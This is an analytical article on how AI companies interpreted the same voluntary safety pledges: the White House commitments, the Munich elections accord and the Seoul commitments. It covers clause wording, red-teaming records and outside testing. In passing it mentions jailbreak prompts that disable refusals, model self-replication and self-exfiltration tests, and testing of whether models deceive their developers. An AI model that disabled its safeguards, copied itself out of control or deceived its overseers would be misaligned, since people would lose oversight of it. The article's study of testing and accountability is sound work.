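# How AI Firms Interpreted the Same Safety Pledges Differently

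## The shared pledges and who signed them

Voluntary AI safety pledges are public, non-binding commitments that several companies sign in the same words. Three prominent ones are the White House Voluntary AI Commitments of 2023, the accord on elections that technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each contains clauses on matters such as testing models for dangers, warning other companies about risks, and marking AI-generated images and audio. Because the signatories accepted the same clauses at roughly the same time, outsiders can compare their conduct to see how each company interpreted a clause. Eight companies signed all three pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

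| Pledge | Joined | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Munich AI Elections Accord | 16 February 2024 | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Arm, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection, LinkedIn, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI, Snap, Stability AI, TikTok, Trend Micro, Truepic, X |
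| | Later | Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia, Zefr |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| | 7 February 2025 | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

### The White House commitments

The first seven companies accepted the eight clauses of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The clauses cover red teaming, information sharing, protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, marking of AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies meant the clauses to stay in effect until regulations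 on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. When the White House announced eight more signatories in September 2023, it called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple signed ten months later, and the administration announced this in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

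The two groups of companies in 2023 signed slightly different documents. In the July version, clauses that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they apply to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. Cohere could therefore trigger such a clause by improving on its own last model, while Meta would need a model more powerful than any company had on the market at the time of the July version. The September version also adds a sentence saying that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in building AI. Most of the remaining text is identical, so the two groups can be compared for most purposes, as long as the comparison accounts for the difference in which models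 are covered. The White House did not specify in its 2024 announcement which version Apple had signed.

Both versions oblige signatories to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum. In their founding statement (Anthropic, 2023), the four companies promised "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information on AI risks with one another and with governments. They opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, meaning models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, and that show a strong commitment to safety. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing, but thought the three might still share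 information case by case. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, after meeting the forum's requirement to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of safety work. A signatory that builds no frontier models cannot meet the membership conditions, so it has to satisfy the clause through another body.

### The Munich accord

The Munich signatories are a more mixed group that includes AI developers, social media platforms, security companies and Arm, which designs computer processors. Twenty companies signed at the launch, and the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27, counting LinkedIn and GitHub separately from Microsoft, which owns both.

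The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) concerns convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. Its eight commitments include attaching machine-readable marks to such content, looking for it on the companies' own platforms, and telling the public what each company is doing about it. The commitments run only "through 2024" and do not cover research models or models that companies sell mainly to other businesses. The launch announcement, the AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), adds that they apply only where they are relevant to the services a company provides. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) called on companies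 to commit to the accord for future elections.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments secured the third pledge for the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. Its signatories are the most international of the three groups, with companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and France as well as the United States. Their main commitment was to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would explain how it would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. If it could not do so, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

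The UK government added four more companies to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, and noted that the Paris summit would take place the following week. A late signatory that had not already drafted a framework had almost no time to write one before the summit.

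In 2023, the G7 countries also issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 commitments on matters such as risk management, data protection and transparency reports. Companies have not signed it in the way they signed the other three, so there is less to compare.

### Legal standing, and the change of administration in 2025

No regulator can fine a company for breaking any of these pledges. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, called the Munich promises "entirely unenforceable", and Ee and O'Brien questioned how much force the White House commitments would have without legislation.

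President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 built on the White House commitments, according to his administration. Donald Trump rescinded that order on taking office in January 2025, TechTarget reported. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid the commitments themselves. By their own terms, they last until regulation replaces them, regardless of who is president. But the administration that had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities was no longer in office, and the web pages that announced the commitments are now marked as historical material.

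In 2026 Trump signed his own order, which set up a separate voluntary scheme. Under it, companies may give the government their most advanced models for security review before public release, according to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* puts the early access period at 30 days.

### What the main terms mean

Red teaming means trying to make a model fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a chemist might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The exercise is internal if the chemist works for the developer and external if the developer brings in someone from outside.

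Information sharing means giving other companies or governments non-public knowledge about risks, capabilities or attacks. For example, a developer might find a prompt that disables its model's refusals and privately warn its competitors. A blog post for the general public does not count as information sharing here.

Provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from, including whether AI made it. Content Credentials, the best-known form, are signed data attached to a file under a standard from the industry coalition C2PA. They can name the program that generated an image. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal in the content itself that a detector can read. The two fail in different ways; for example, a screenshot of an image loses the attached data but may keep the watermark.

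A system card, which some companies call a "model card", is a report that a company publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will test all its advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example.

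### Why companies differ under the same text

Companies that signed the same clause may behave differently because they read it differently, because they make different products, or because some broke the pledge.

Companies interpreted the same pledges differently because the wording was loose. The White House signatories committed "generally" to protecting children, among other aims. Wang and colleagues observe that a company could serve this aim by stopping its model from producing child sexual abuse material, or by monitoring how young children use it, and that these protect children in very different senses. One company could do only the first and another only the second, and both could truthfully report that they had kept the promise. More precise drafting can raise the level of minimal compliance, which is the least a company can do and still make that claim.

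A more innocent explanation is that the companies make different products. By Wang and colleagues' count, only eight of the 16 White House signatories develop models that produce audio or images, so the other eight had nothing to mark under the clause on marking such content. Rewording the clause would not make those eight behave like Google or OpenAI, nor should it. Drafters can, however, state which clauses apply to which kind of company, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Their example is the duty to protect model weights, which fell on some signatories that largely do not develop models.

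A broken promise is easiest to recognise when the public can check whether it was kept. Seoul signatories had to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, at one stage named six signatories that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Even here, a company might answer that it no longer builds frontier models, and the dispute would again be about which products the pledge covers.

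It is therefore fairest to check first whether the company has a product that the clause concerns. If it has none, its inaction proves little. If it has one, the next question is whether what the company did fits any reasonable reading of the clause. There is good reason to call the promise broken only if neither the lack of a product nor a different reading explains the company's conduct, and in practice the causes often mix.

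### Why the evidence comes from the companies

Sorting cases this way requires knowing what the companies did, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor its commitments. Signatories promised to publish reports on their models, including their red teaming, but not evidence on the other clauses. A company could pass warnings to the government for years without saying anything in public and still comply with the commitments as written.

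Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this silence. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights might help a thief, and a company may not have the right to release information it exchanges with a government. Wang and colleagues accept both points but argue that most signatories could disclose more without harming security or business. The disclosures companies do make are often progress reports on themselves, such as OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which came out days before the Paris summit.

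The signatories of the Munich accord promised transparency to the public but delivered little. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that they had not agreed on how to measure progress and that outsiders could not audit their claims. Its reviewers relied on the companies' own statements, which they took as true without checking.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) gave the same lowest rating to companies that reported no progress and to companies that sent no report. According to its method appendix, 65.5 percent of those ratings were due to a missing report. The rest went to companies that reported but did not address a particular commitment. Anthropic, for example, covered seven of the eight commitments in a letter to Senator Mark Warner but left out public education,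 so the reviewers marked that one as not met. That rating is based only on the letter and doesn't establish whether Anthropic did the work.

Outsiders depend less on company statements when they can check a promise in the product itself. For example, anyone with the right detector can generate an image and check whether it carries a mark.

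## What the clauses require, word by word

Each of the eight clauses in the White House pledge has a short heading and a paragraph of detail. A scope sentence near the top of the document limits some of the clauses to certain models. The headings are usually stronger than the detail and the scope sentence, and the administration's public summaries are stronger still. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would test their systems "before their release", share information on managing AI risks, and build mechanisms to ensure that users "know when content is AI-generated". None of these promises appears in the clauses in that form.

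### Red teaming

In the first clause, companies commit to internal and external red teaming in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. Specifically, they commit to "developing" a red-teaming regime for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The regime must be "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed", draw on independent experts, and give significant attention to five areas: chemical, biological and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; models that copy themselves; and societal risks such as discrimination. Companies also agree to publish their red-teaming procedures in the reports they release with their models.

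The White House's September version requires signatories to consider the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", an exception the July version lacks. Adobe, which signed in September, could therefore reasonably skip biological weapons when testing an image generator. OpenAI, which signed in July, reported that testers had checked whether its image generator DALL-E 3 could draw useful instructions for making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had found minimal risk (OpenAI, 2023).

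Neither version sets a minimum number of testers or hours, or a required level of access to the model. Neither defines "independent", so an expert the company chooses and pays probably counts. Companies also decide which releases are "major" and which models are "new". OpenAI, for example, called DALL-E 3 its first major public release of a new model since signing. It also published a system card for GPT-4's vision capabilities, but apparently did not regard them as a new model.

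The clause also sets no deadline. The introduction to the July document mentions a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public, but the clause would arguably let a company bring in its outside experts after the launch. No test result obliges a company to hold back a model. If testers found that a chatbot gave good advice on making nerve agents, the company could still release it without breaking this clause. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not specified whether senior managers must hear the findings before they decide on a release. It was also unclear whether outsiders would test the final version of a model or an earlier one that might still change.

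These details strongly affect what red teaming finds. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises, most of them by AI companies. Some organisations ran one round of testing, while others ran several and used the early results to decide where to look next. Some handpicked experts and gave them few time restrictions, while others relied on crowdworkers with strict time limits. Under time pressure, some testers kept producing whichever kind of harmful output was easiest, so harder risks may have gone untested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results also depend on the testers' instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. A red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, according to the same report, because testers with little access or few resources often miss bugs.

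A company could therefore meet the clause with a small programme. A few employees and two or three outside specialists might each spend a day typing prompts into a chatbot and touch on all five areas, and the company could then describe the procedure in a paragraph of the system card. The clause sets no standard for "detailed", so critics could not cite one to show that this description falls short. Another signatory could give fifty experts six months with a version of the model without safeguards, and both companies could report that they had carried out internal and external red teaming.

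### Information sharing

In the second clause, companies commit to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". The information concerns trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. Because the companies promise only to work toward sharing, a company that attends meetings about how to organise it arguably keeps its promise, even if it never passes on a warning.

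The firmest duty in the clause is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. The clause gives as an example the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The framework is most naturally read as an example of a standard that a forum might work on, so a group that met to discuss how to apply it would probably qualify. A company might also argue that the framework is itself a "mechanism", although that is a strained reading.

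The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and threats, but it doesn't have to, so a company may belong to a forum where nobody shares any. In the September version, this sharing must be consistent with privacy laws and contractual obligations. If a company's contract with a customer forbids it to discuss attacks on the customer's system, the company could therefore stay silent about them. The companies also promise to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia, but only "as appropriate".

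The clause contains no rule on how serious a danger must be before a company reports it, whom the company should tell, or how quickly. Suppose a company discovers a prompt that disables refusals in its own model and probably in its competitors' models. It could fix its own model, tell nobody, and still truthfully say that it had joined a forum and was working toward information sharing.

This clause is stricter than the other two in one respect. It does not mention particular models, so the scope sentence does not restrict it, and a signatory that has released nothing new in years has the same duty as the market leader.

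### Marking AI-generated content

In the fifth clause, companies agree to develop robust "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated", "including provenance and/or watermarking systems". The "and/or" allows one company to attach Content Credentials and another to embed a watermark, even though only the watermark may survive a screenshot. The clause contains no test of robustness, such as a list of edits a mark should survive.

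The clause does not cover text. Ee and O'Brien noted that text is technically difficult to watermark, but could not tell whether this or politics explained the omission. A signatory's chatbot can therefore write a fake news article without marking it, though a realistic fake photograph accompanying the article may need a mark. The clause also excludes audio and images that people can readily distinguish from reality, and the default voices of AI assistants. A mark should identify the service or model that made the content but doesn't need to identify the user.

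The duty to mark content applies only to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so a company that has not finished its watermarking system does not have to mark anything yet. It has also agreed to develop such a system, but with no deadline. It could work on the system for years while releasing unmarked image generators, and it would clearly break the promise only if it made no attempt at all. This creates a poor incentive, because a company that finishes its watermark early must also start using it early.

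OpenAI's October 2023 update illustrates the trigger. The company treated DALL-E 3 as within the scope of its red-teaming commitment. But it was still developing its approach to provenance, which it said it would deploy across its new frontier systems "once this approach is developed". If DALL-E 3 came out before OpenAI had finished a marking system, the clause did not require the company to mark the model's images.

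Companies also promise to develop "tools or APIs" that can determine whether their system created a piece of content. (An API is an interface through which other programs can use a service.) The clause does not specify who should have access to these tools. At the time, OpenAI was internally evaluating a classifier, a program that estimates whether an image came from DALL-E 3. A tool that only employees can use might satisfy this wording, though it would do little to help users understand what they are looking at.

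### Which models the clauses cover

The July scope sentence sets the threshold at the "current industry frontier", while the September sentence sets it at the signing company's own best model. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July version. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the July commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

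Neither sentence specifies how to measure whether a model is "overall more powerful". A model that is worse than its predecessors at most tasks but much better at breaking into computers would fall outside both, even though it might be more dangerous.

The July sentence is also ambiguous because the "current" frontier could mean the best models of July 2023, when the companies signed, or the best models at the time of each new release. The difference grows every year, as almost any new model from a leading company now beats the models of July 2023.

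In an invented example, a company called Tern releases a flagship model that is the most powerful on the market. A month later it releases Tern Lite, which is cheaper and slightly weaker than the flagship but far better than any model from July 2023. Both can generate images, and Tern has a working watermark. The table shows which clauses cover Tern Lite.

| Clause | September version | July version, compared with the models of July 2023 | July version, compared with the models on the market at release |
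|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming regime | No | Yes | No |
| Information sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marking of images | No | Yes | No |

Under the September version, Tern Lite is exempt from red teaming and marking because the company already has a better model. Under the July version, Tern Lite is covered if the frontier stays where it was in July 2023. If the frontier moves, it now includes Tern's own flagship, so Tern Lite is again exempt. The exemption makes some sense for red teaming, since a slightly weaker version of a model that experts have already tested may add little risk. It makes less sense for marking, because a fake photograph from Tern Lite is as deceptive as one from the flagship, and the cheaper model may well have more users.

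The answer changes again if Tern uses the flagship only internally. The September version compares a new model with the most advanced one "produced by" the company, released or not, so Tern Lite would still be exempt. The July version compares it with released models, so Tern Lite would be covered if it were the strongest model on the market.

A critic could argue that Tern must do some red teaming in every case, because the heading of the first clause refers to "models or systems" in general and the words "within scope" appear only in the detail. Tern would probably reply that the detail defines what the heading means, and nothing in the document settles the argument.

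### The same subjects in the Seoul and Munich texts

| Subject | White House | Seoul | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | "Developing" a regime for major public releases | Internal and external red teaming for "severe and novel threats" | "Assessing" models for risks of deceptive election content |
| Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing; set up or join a forum | "Work toward" sharing; give trusted actors more detail "as appropriate" | Share best practices; explore ways to share tools and signals |
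| Marking | Provenance "and/or" watermarking, once a system exists | Mechanisms for audio and visual content | "Working toward attaching" machine-readable information, "as appropriate" |

Signatories to the commitments that the UK government announced in Seoul agree to implement "current best practices". The list of these practices repeats the headings of the White House clauses almost word for word but omits the detail. A Seoul signatory therefore can't excuse an unmarked image generator by saying that its watermark is unfinished. But the Seoul commitments also don't list five areas to test or explicitly require signatories to use independent experts in red teaming.

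The Seoul text covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a company is covered if it catches up with its competitors. Under the July White House text, it would have to overtake them. Tern Lite would be a borderline case because it almost matches the flagship.

The Seoul commitments narrow two of the gaps in the White House clause on red teaming. Signatories must assess risks before they deploy a model, and they must not deploy it if they cannot keep the risks below a threshold that each company sets for itself. The role of outsiders remains weak. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and they must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess the risks, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders play no part.

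The wording of the AI Elections Accord, signed in Munich, makes some methods optional and others required. Signatories commit to "seeking to detect" deceptive election content on their own platforms. This "might include" using detection software, reading the marks that other companies attach, letting creators disclose their use of AI, or giving the public a way to report suspicious content, so a platform can choose any of these or use another method. Signatories also promise to strengthen the industry "by sharing best practices and exploring pathways to share" tools and technical signals. The word "by" makes the method part of the promise, so a company that shared no best practices would have broken it, but a company only has to explore the possibility of sharing tools and signals.

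The accord's prevention goal is even looser. It is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions", so a company could meet it by doing research and deploying nothing. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) observed in the Associated Press article *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the companies had not committed to banning or removing deepfakes.

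### Reasons for the loose wording

The best reason to write such clauses loosely is that nobody yet knows how to test advanced models well. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that even legal duties to red-team should stay fairly abstract for now. Testers have to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show, the best techniques differ from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know them best. Detailed rules could quickly become obsolete and encourage companies to tick boxes. The White House clause itself calls the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry". The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain the changes publicly.

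This argument doesn't support all three clauses equally. Schuett and colleagues think that rules on information sharing should be "quite specific", because it is relatively clear what governments need to know and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They also favour rather specific rules on marking, since standards such as C2PA's already exist, though they consider current techniques somewhat unreliable. By this reasoning, the information-sharing clause should have been the most precise of the three, but it is arguably the vaguest. The red-teaming clause could also have specified when to test, since that is not a scientific question, and the administration's own summary specified testing before release.

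Schuett and colleagues' case for general principles also depends on regulators and third parties closely overseeing how companies apply them. The White House pledge had no such oversight, so each company was left to judge its own interpretation.

The clauses are also vague because the signatories vary so much that one detailed rule would have suited neither Palantir nor Stability AI. Wang and colleagues add that flexible commitments let companies try different methods and apply them across countries with different laws. But they do not think this justifies the vagueness, because a pledge can leave the method open and still state the goal and what would count as evidence of reaching it. When they turned the clauses into yes-or-no indicators, the ambiguous wording was one of the main reasons their scorers initially disagreed.

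Vague wording also makes it easier to collect signatures. O'Brien and Swenson thought it had likely helped win over such a diverse group of companies in Munich, including X, whose owner Elon Musk had sharply reduced its content-moderation teams. X's presence was one of the day's biggest surprises. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the accord was not an attempt to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". Even so, Midjourney, a popular image generator, did not sign. The White House probably faced a similar problem. As Ee and O'Brien noted, Meta let people download some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more reluctant to. The pledge contained no rule on when a company may release models this way, and a strict one might well have kept a company from signing.

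Precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the White House pledge had no enforcement terms, but that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The commission has treated broken public promises as such practices before. No direct evidence shows that this risk influenced the drafting, but it would give a company's lawyers good reason to prefer soft verbs. A single omission could bring a complaint against a company that had promised to share every dangerous finding, but would be easy to defend if the company had promised only to "work toward" sharing.

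## What firms reported about red teaming

Companies that signed the White House pledge described very different work as red teaming. OpenAI recruited outside experts to look for dangerous abilities in its models, Cohere took part in a public contest, and Adobe cited penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's software. Some variety was reasonable, because an image generator and a chatbot pose different risks. The pledge's red-teaming clause allowed the rest by leaving the term undefined.

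### The record at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues searched what the signatories had published up to 31 December 2024, focusing on each company's flagship model. The table shows their findings for nine of the 16 companies. "Contest" refers to the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023.

| Company and model | Who tested | Risks covered | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
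| OpenAI, o1 | Staff; a network of outside experts | All five areas in the clause | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Staff; outside biosecurity experts; contest | All five areas, on a generous reading | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | Company-wide red team; small outside groups; contest | Weapons and societal risks, but not tool use | No, only a description of the tests |
| Meta, Llama 3.3 | Staff; outside experts; contest | Weapons and privacy among others, but not self-replication or tool use | No, only the methods |
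| Microsoft, Phi-4 | Internal AI Red Team; role of outsiders unclear | A broad range, but not self-replication | Yes |
| Amazon, Nova | Staff; a brief mention of outsiders | Safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but not self-replication or tool use | No |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 340B | Internal AI red team; contest | Misuse, societal risks and security, with too little on weapons and cyberattacks | Yes |
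| Cohere, Command R+ | Contest | None stated | No |
| Adobe, Firefly Image 3 | Staff; security researchers, partly through a bug bounty | Unclear | No |

The criteria behind this record did not include how long testers worked or what access they had, so similar entries may hide large differences.

Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with covering all five risk areas. The credit to Anthropic was generous, since their note on its coverage mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. But it was defensible, because Anthropic had also published test results on whether Claude 3.5 could replicate autonomously.

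Amazon reported manual red teaming by its staff and several rounds of testing. There was no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use, both of which the clause lists. Wang and colleagues' entries on outside testers conflict. In one, they found no evidence of external red teaming at Amazon, while in another they noted that Amazon's technical report on Nova mentions it but gives no results. They probably wanted a description of what the outside testers did, which a passing mention doesn't provide.

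Other signatories reported red teaming but gave few details. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but did not say which risks they covered. IBM recruited volunteers from its own staff and brought in another company to test its Granite model, but did not describe that company's methods. Salesforce and IBM may each have done as much red teaming as Google. But the clause requires companies to publish their procedures, so a count of exercises alone is arguably too little for any model the clause covers.

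Adobe's Firefly generates images, so under the September version the company could skip testing it for self-replication and biological weapons. It still had to test for discrimination, because an image generator can draw every doctor as a man. Adobe did not make clear whether its red team had looked for this kind of bias.

Microsoft's products also help explain its position. It reported that it was building up external red teaming, but didn't say whether outsiders had tested its own models. Its flagship at the time, Phi-4, was a small model, much weaker than the OpenAI models Microsoft sold access to. Phi-4 was therefore probably below the July version's threshold, so Microsoft may not have been required to red-team it at all.

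Scale AI tests other developers' models commercially and had red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI, but it described no internal red teaming of Donovan, its own product for military and intelligence planning. The clause concerns a company's own releases, so Scale AI's work for OpenAI did not count towards it.

### Different activities under one name

The most demanding kind of red teaming in the companies' documents is open-ended probing by experts. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic reports that biology and chemistry specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant that the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 that it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 that it had insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

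The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model's help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while another gave it a 0. With panels this small, the result depends heavily on whom the company invites. The clause sets no minimum number of experts, so a company could have consulted only the chemist who gave the 0. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used nine biology experts and two chemistry experts.

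Anthropic also uses the term for an exercise that measures how much a model can do, which it calls "beneficial red teaming". Red teaming usually means looking for ways to make a model fail or do harm. In Anthropic's exercise, five biologists worked with specialists in language models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included experts on plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. This is useful evidence on whether a model can replace scarce expertise, a question that also matters for weapons.

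Microsoft developed PyRIT, a software framework for red teaming generative models, and Amazon and Apple also reported using automated methods alongside people. Software can try far more prompts than a person can, but it tests only for the risks its designers had in mind. According to Wang and colleagues, PyRIT covered a broad range of risks but not self-replication.

Some companies offered results from benchmarks, which test every model with the same fixed questions. Cohere published its model's scores on BOLD, a benchmark for toxic and biased text, and IBM published evaluations in many risk areas. Wang and colleagues accepted neither as a substitute for red teaming under the clause. This seems right, because much of a red team's work is following up suspicious answers, which fixed questions don't allow. Benchmarks are still better for comparing models, since two panels of experts rarely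 ask the same questions.

Security testing is the oldest meaning of "red teaming" in the software industry, and the closest to Adobe's practice. A penetration tester who might find a way to steal customers' files from the servers that run Firefly could easily miss that Firefly produces racist caricatures, because the software would be working as its engineers intended. Adobe's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, did extend to Firefly. But the pledge has a separate clause on bounties, and it would be strange if the same bounty also satisfied the clause on red teaming.

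The public contest in 2023 was the easiest way for firms to claim outside testing. Wang and colleagues accepted it as external red teaming for Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, although they rejected Salesforce's two external exercises for lack of detail. But the clause covers each major new release, and the contest could not have tested Command R+, which Cohere released in 2024. A contest also lets the public choose what to attack, so it may leave whole areas of risk untested.

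Most of these differences come from the pledge's wording. Cohere, Google and Anthropic all made chatbots or the models behind them, so differences between their products do not explain why one entered a contest and another convened panels of weapons experts. The drafters could have prevented much of the confusion by requiring people with relevant expertise to try to elicit harmful behaviour from each new model, and by stating that benchmarks, bounties and penetration tests do not count as red teaming.

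### Whether Meta's cyber tests covered self-replication

About a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, one of the five areas in the clause. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test for self-replication specifically but did assess its models' autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

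This answer has some merit. The clause requires attention to the ability but doesn't prescribe a test. A model would probably have to break through the developer's security to escape from a well-guarded data centre, and a model that fails at much simpler hacking tasks is unlikely to manage this. If Meta's models did badly on the cyber tests, a separate test of self-replication might have added little.

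But the clause lists cyber capabilities separately from self-replication, and the drafters would have had no reason to list both if a cyber test covered self-replication. The argument about data centres is also weaker for Meta than for most companies, because Meta let the public download its Llama models. A model whose weights are already public doesn't need to steal them to replicate. It would need to obtain a computer, perhaps by renting a server, then install the software and keep it running, and a hacking test reveals little about whether it could.

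Meta's substitution therefore meets the clause only on a lenient reading. The company had a better defence, which its spokesperson did not use in Transformer's account. Meta signed the July version, so it could have argued that the clause did not yet apply to its models because they were no more powerful than the best on the market. Whether that argument holds depends on which frontier the July version refers to.

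Meta later tested something closer to the listed ability. Its safety report on its 2026 model Muse Spark covers "instrumental self-exfiltration", according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies itself out of its developer's control. Meta rated the overall risk of losing control of Muse Spark as moderate or lower.

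### Outside testing in 2026

For its index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether independent organisations had tested their most capable public model for dangerous abilities or tendencies before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered yes. The table combines their answers with the institute's findings from their system cards, up to 3 June 2026.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
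|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Irregular, SecureBio, UK and US government institutes | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design, HandshakeAI, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio |
| Risks | Biology, cyberattacks, deception, weak safeguards | Cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Biology, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful requests |
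| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | No answer | Two to three weeks | No answer |
| Deepest access | A version that has not learned to refuse | An unreleased version, including its reasoning | The model without safety filters | A version that has not learned to refuse |
| Outside tests finished before broad internal use | No | No answer | No answer | Yes |
| Publication of findings from before release | With OpenAI's approval | After Anthropic's review and possible redaction | In Google's own summary | No answer |

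The index does not cover Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere or Adobe, so it can't show whether they have changed their practice since 2024. Of the companies it covers, OpenAI gave by far the fullest answers. Anthropic and Meta left several questions blank, which isn't evidence that they did less.

The companies often used the same few specialist testers. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, worked on the models of three of the four companies, and Irregular and SecureBio each worked on those of two. Testers also have limited time. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it was already running a longer-term assessment with OpenAI. A pledge requiring every signatory to use such specialists for every release might not have been feasible.

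None of the four companies named an outside tester for discrimination, although the White House clause lists discrimination. This may be because the question concerned dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Google's testers did examine other harms to society, including radicalisation and damage to democracy.

#### Independence and payment

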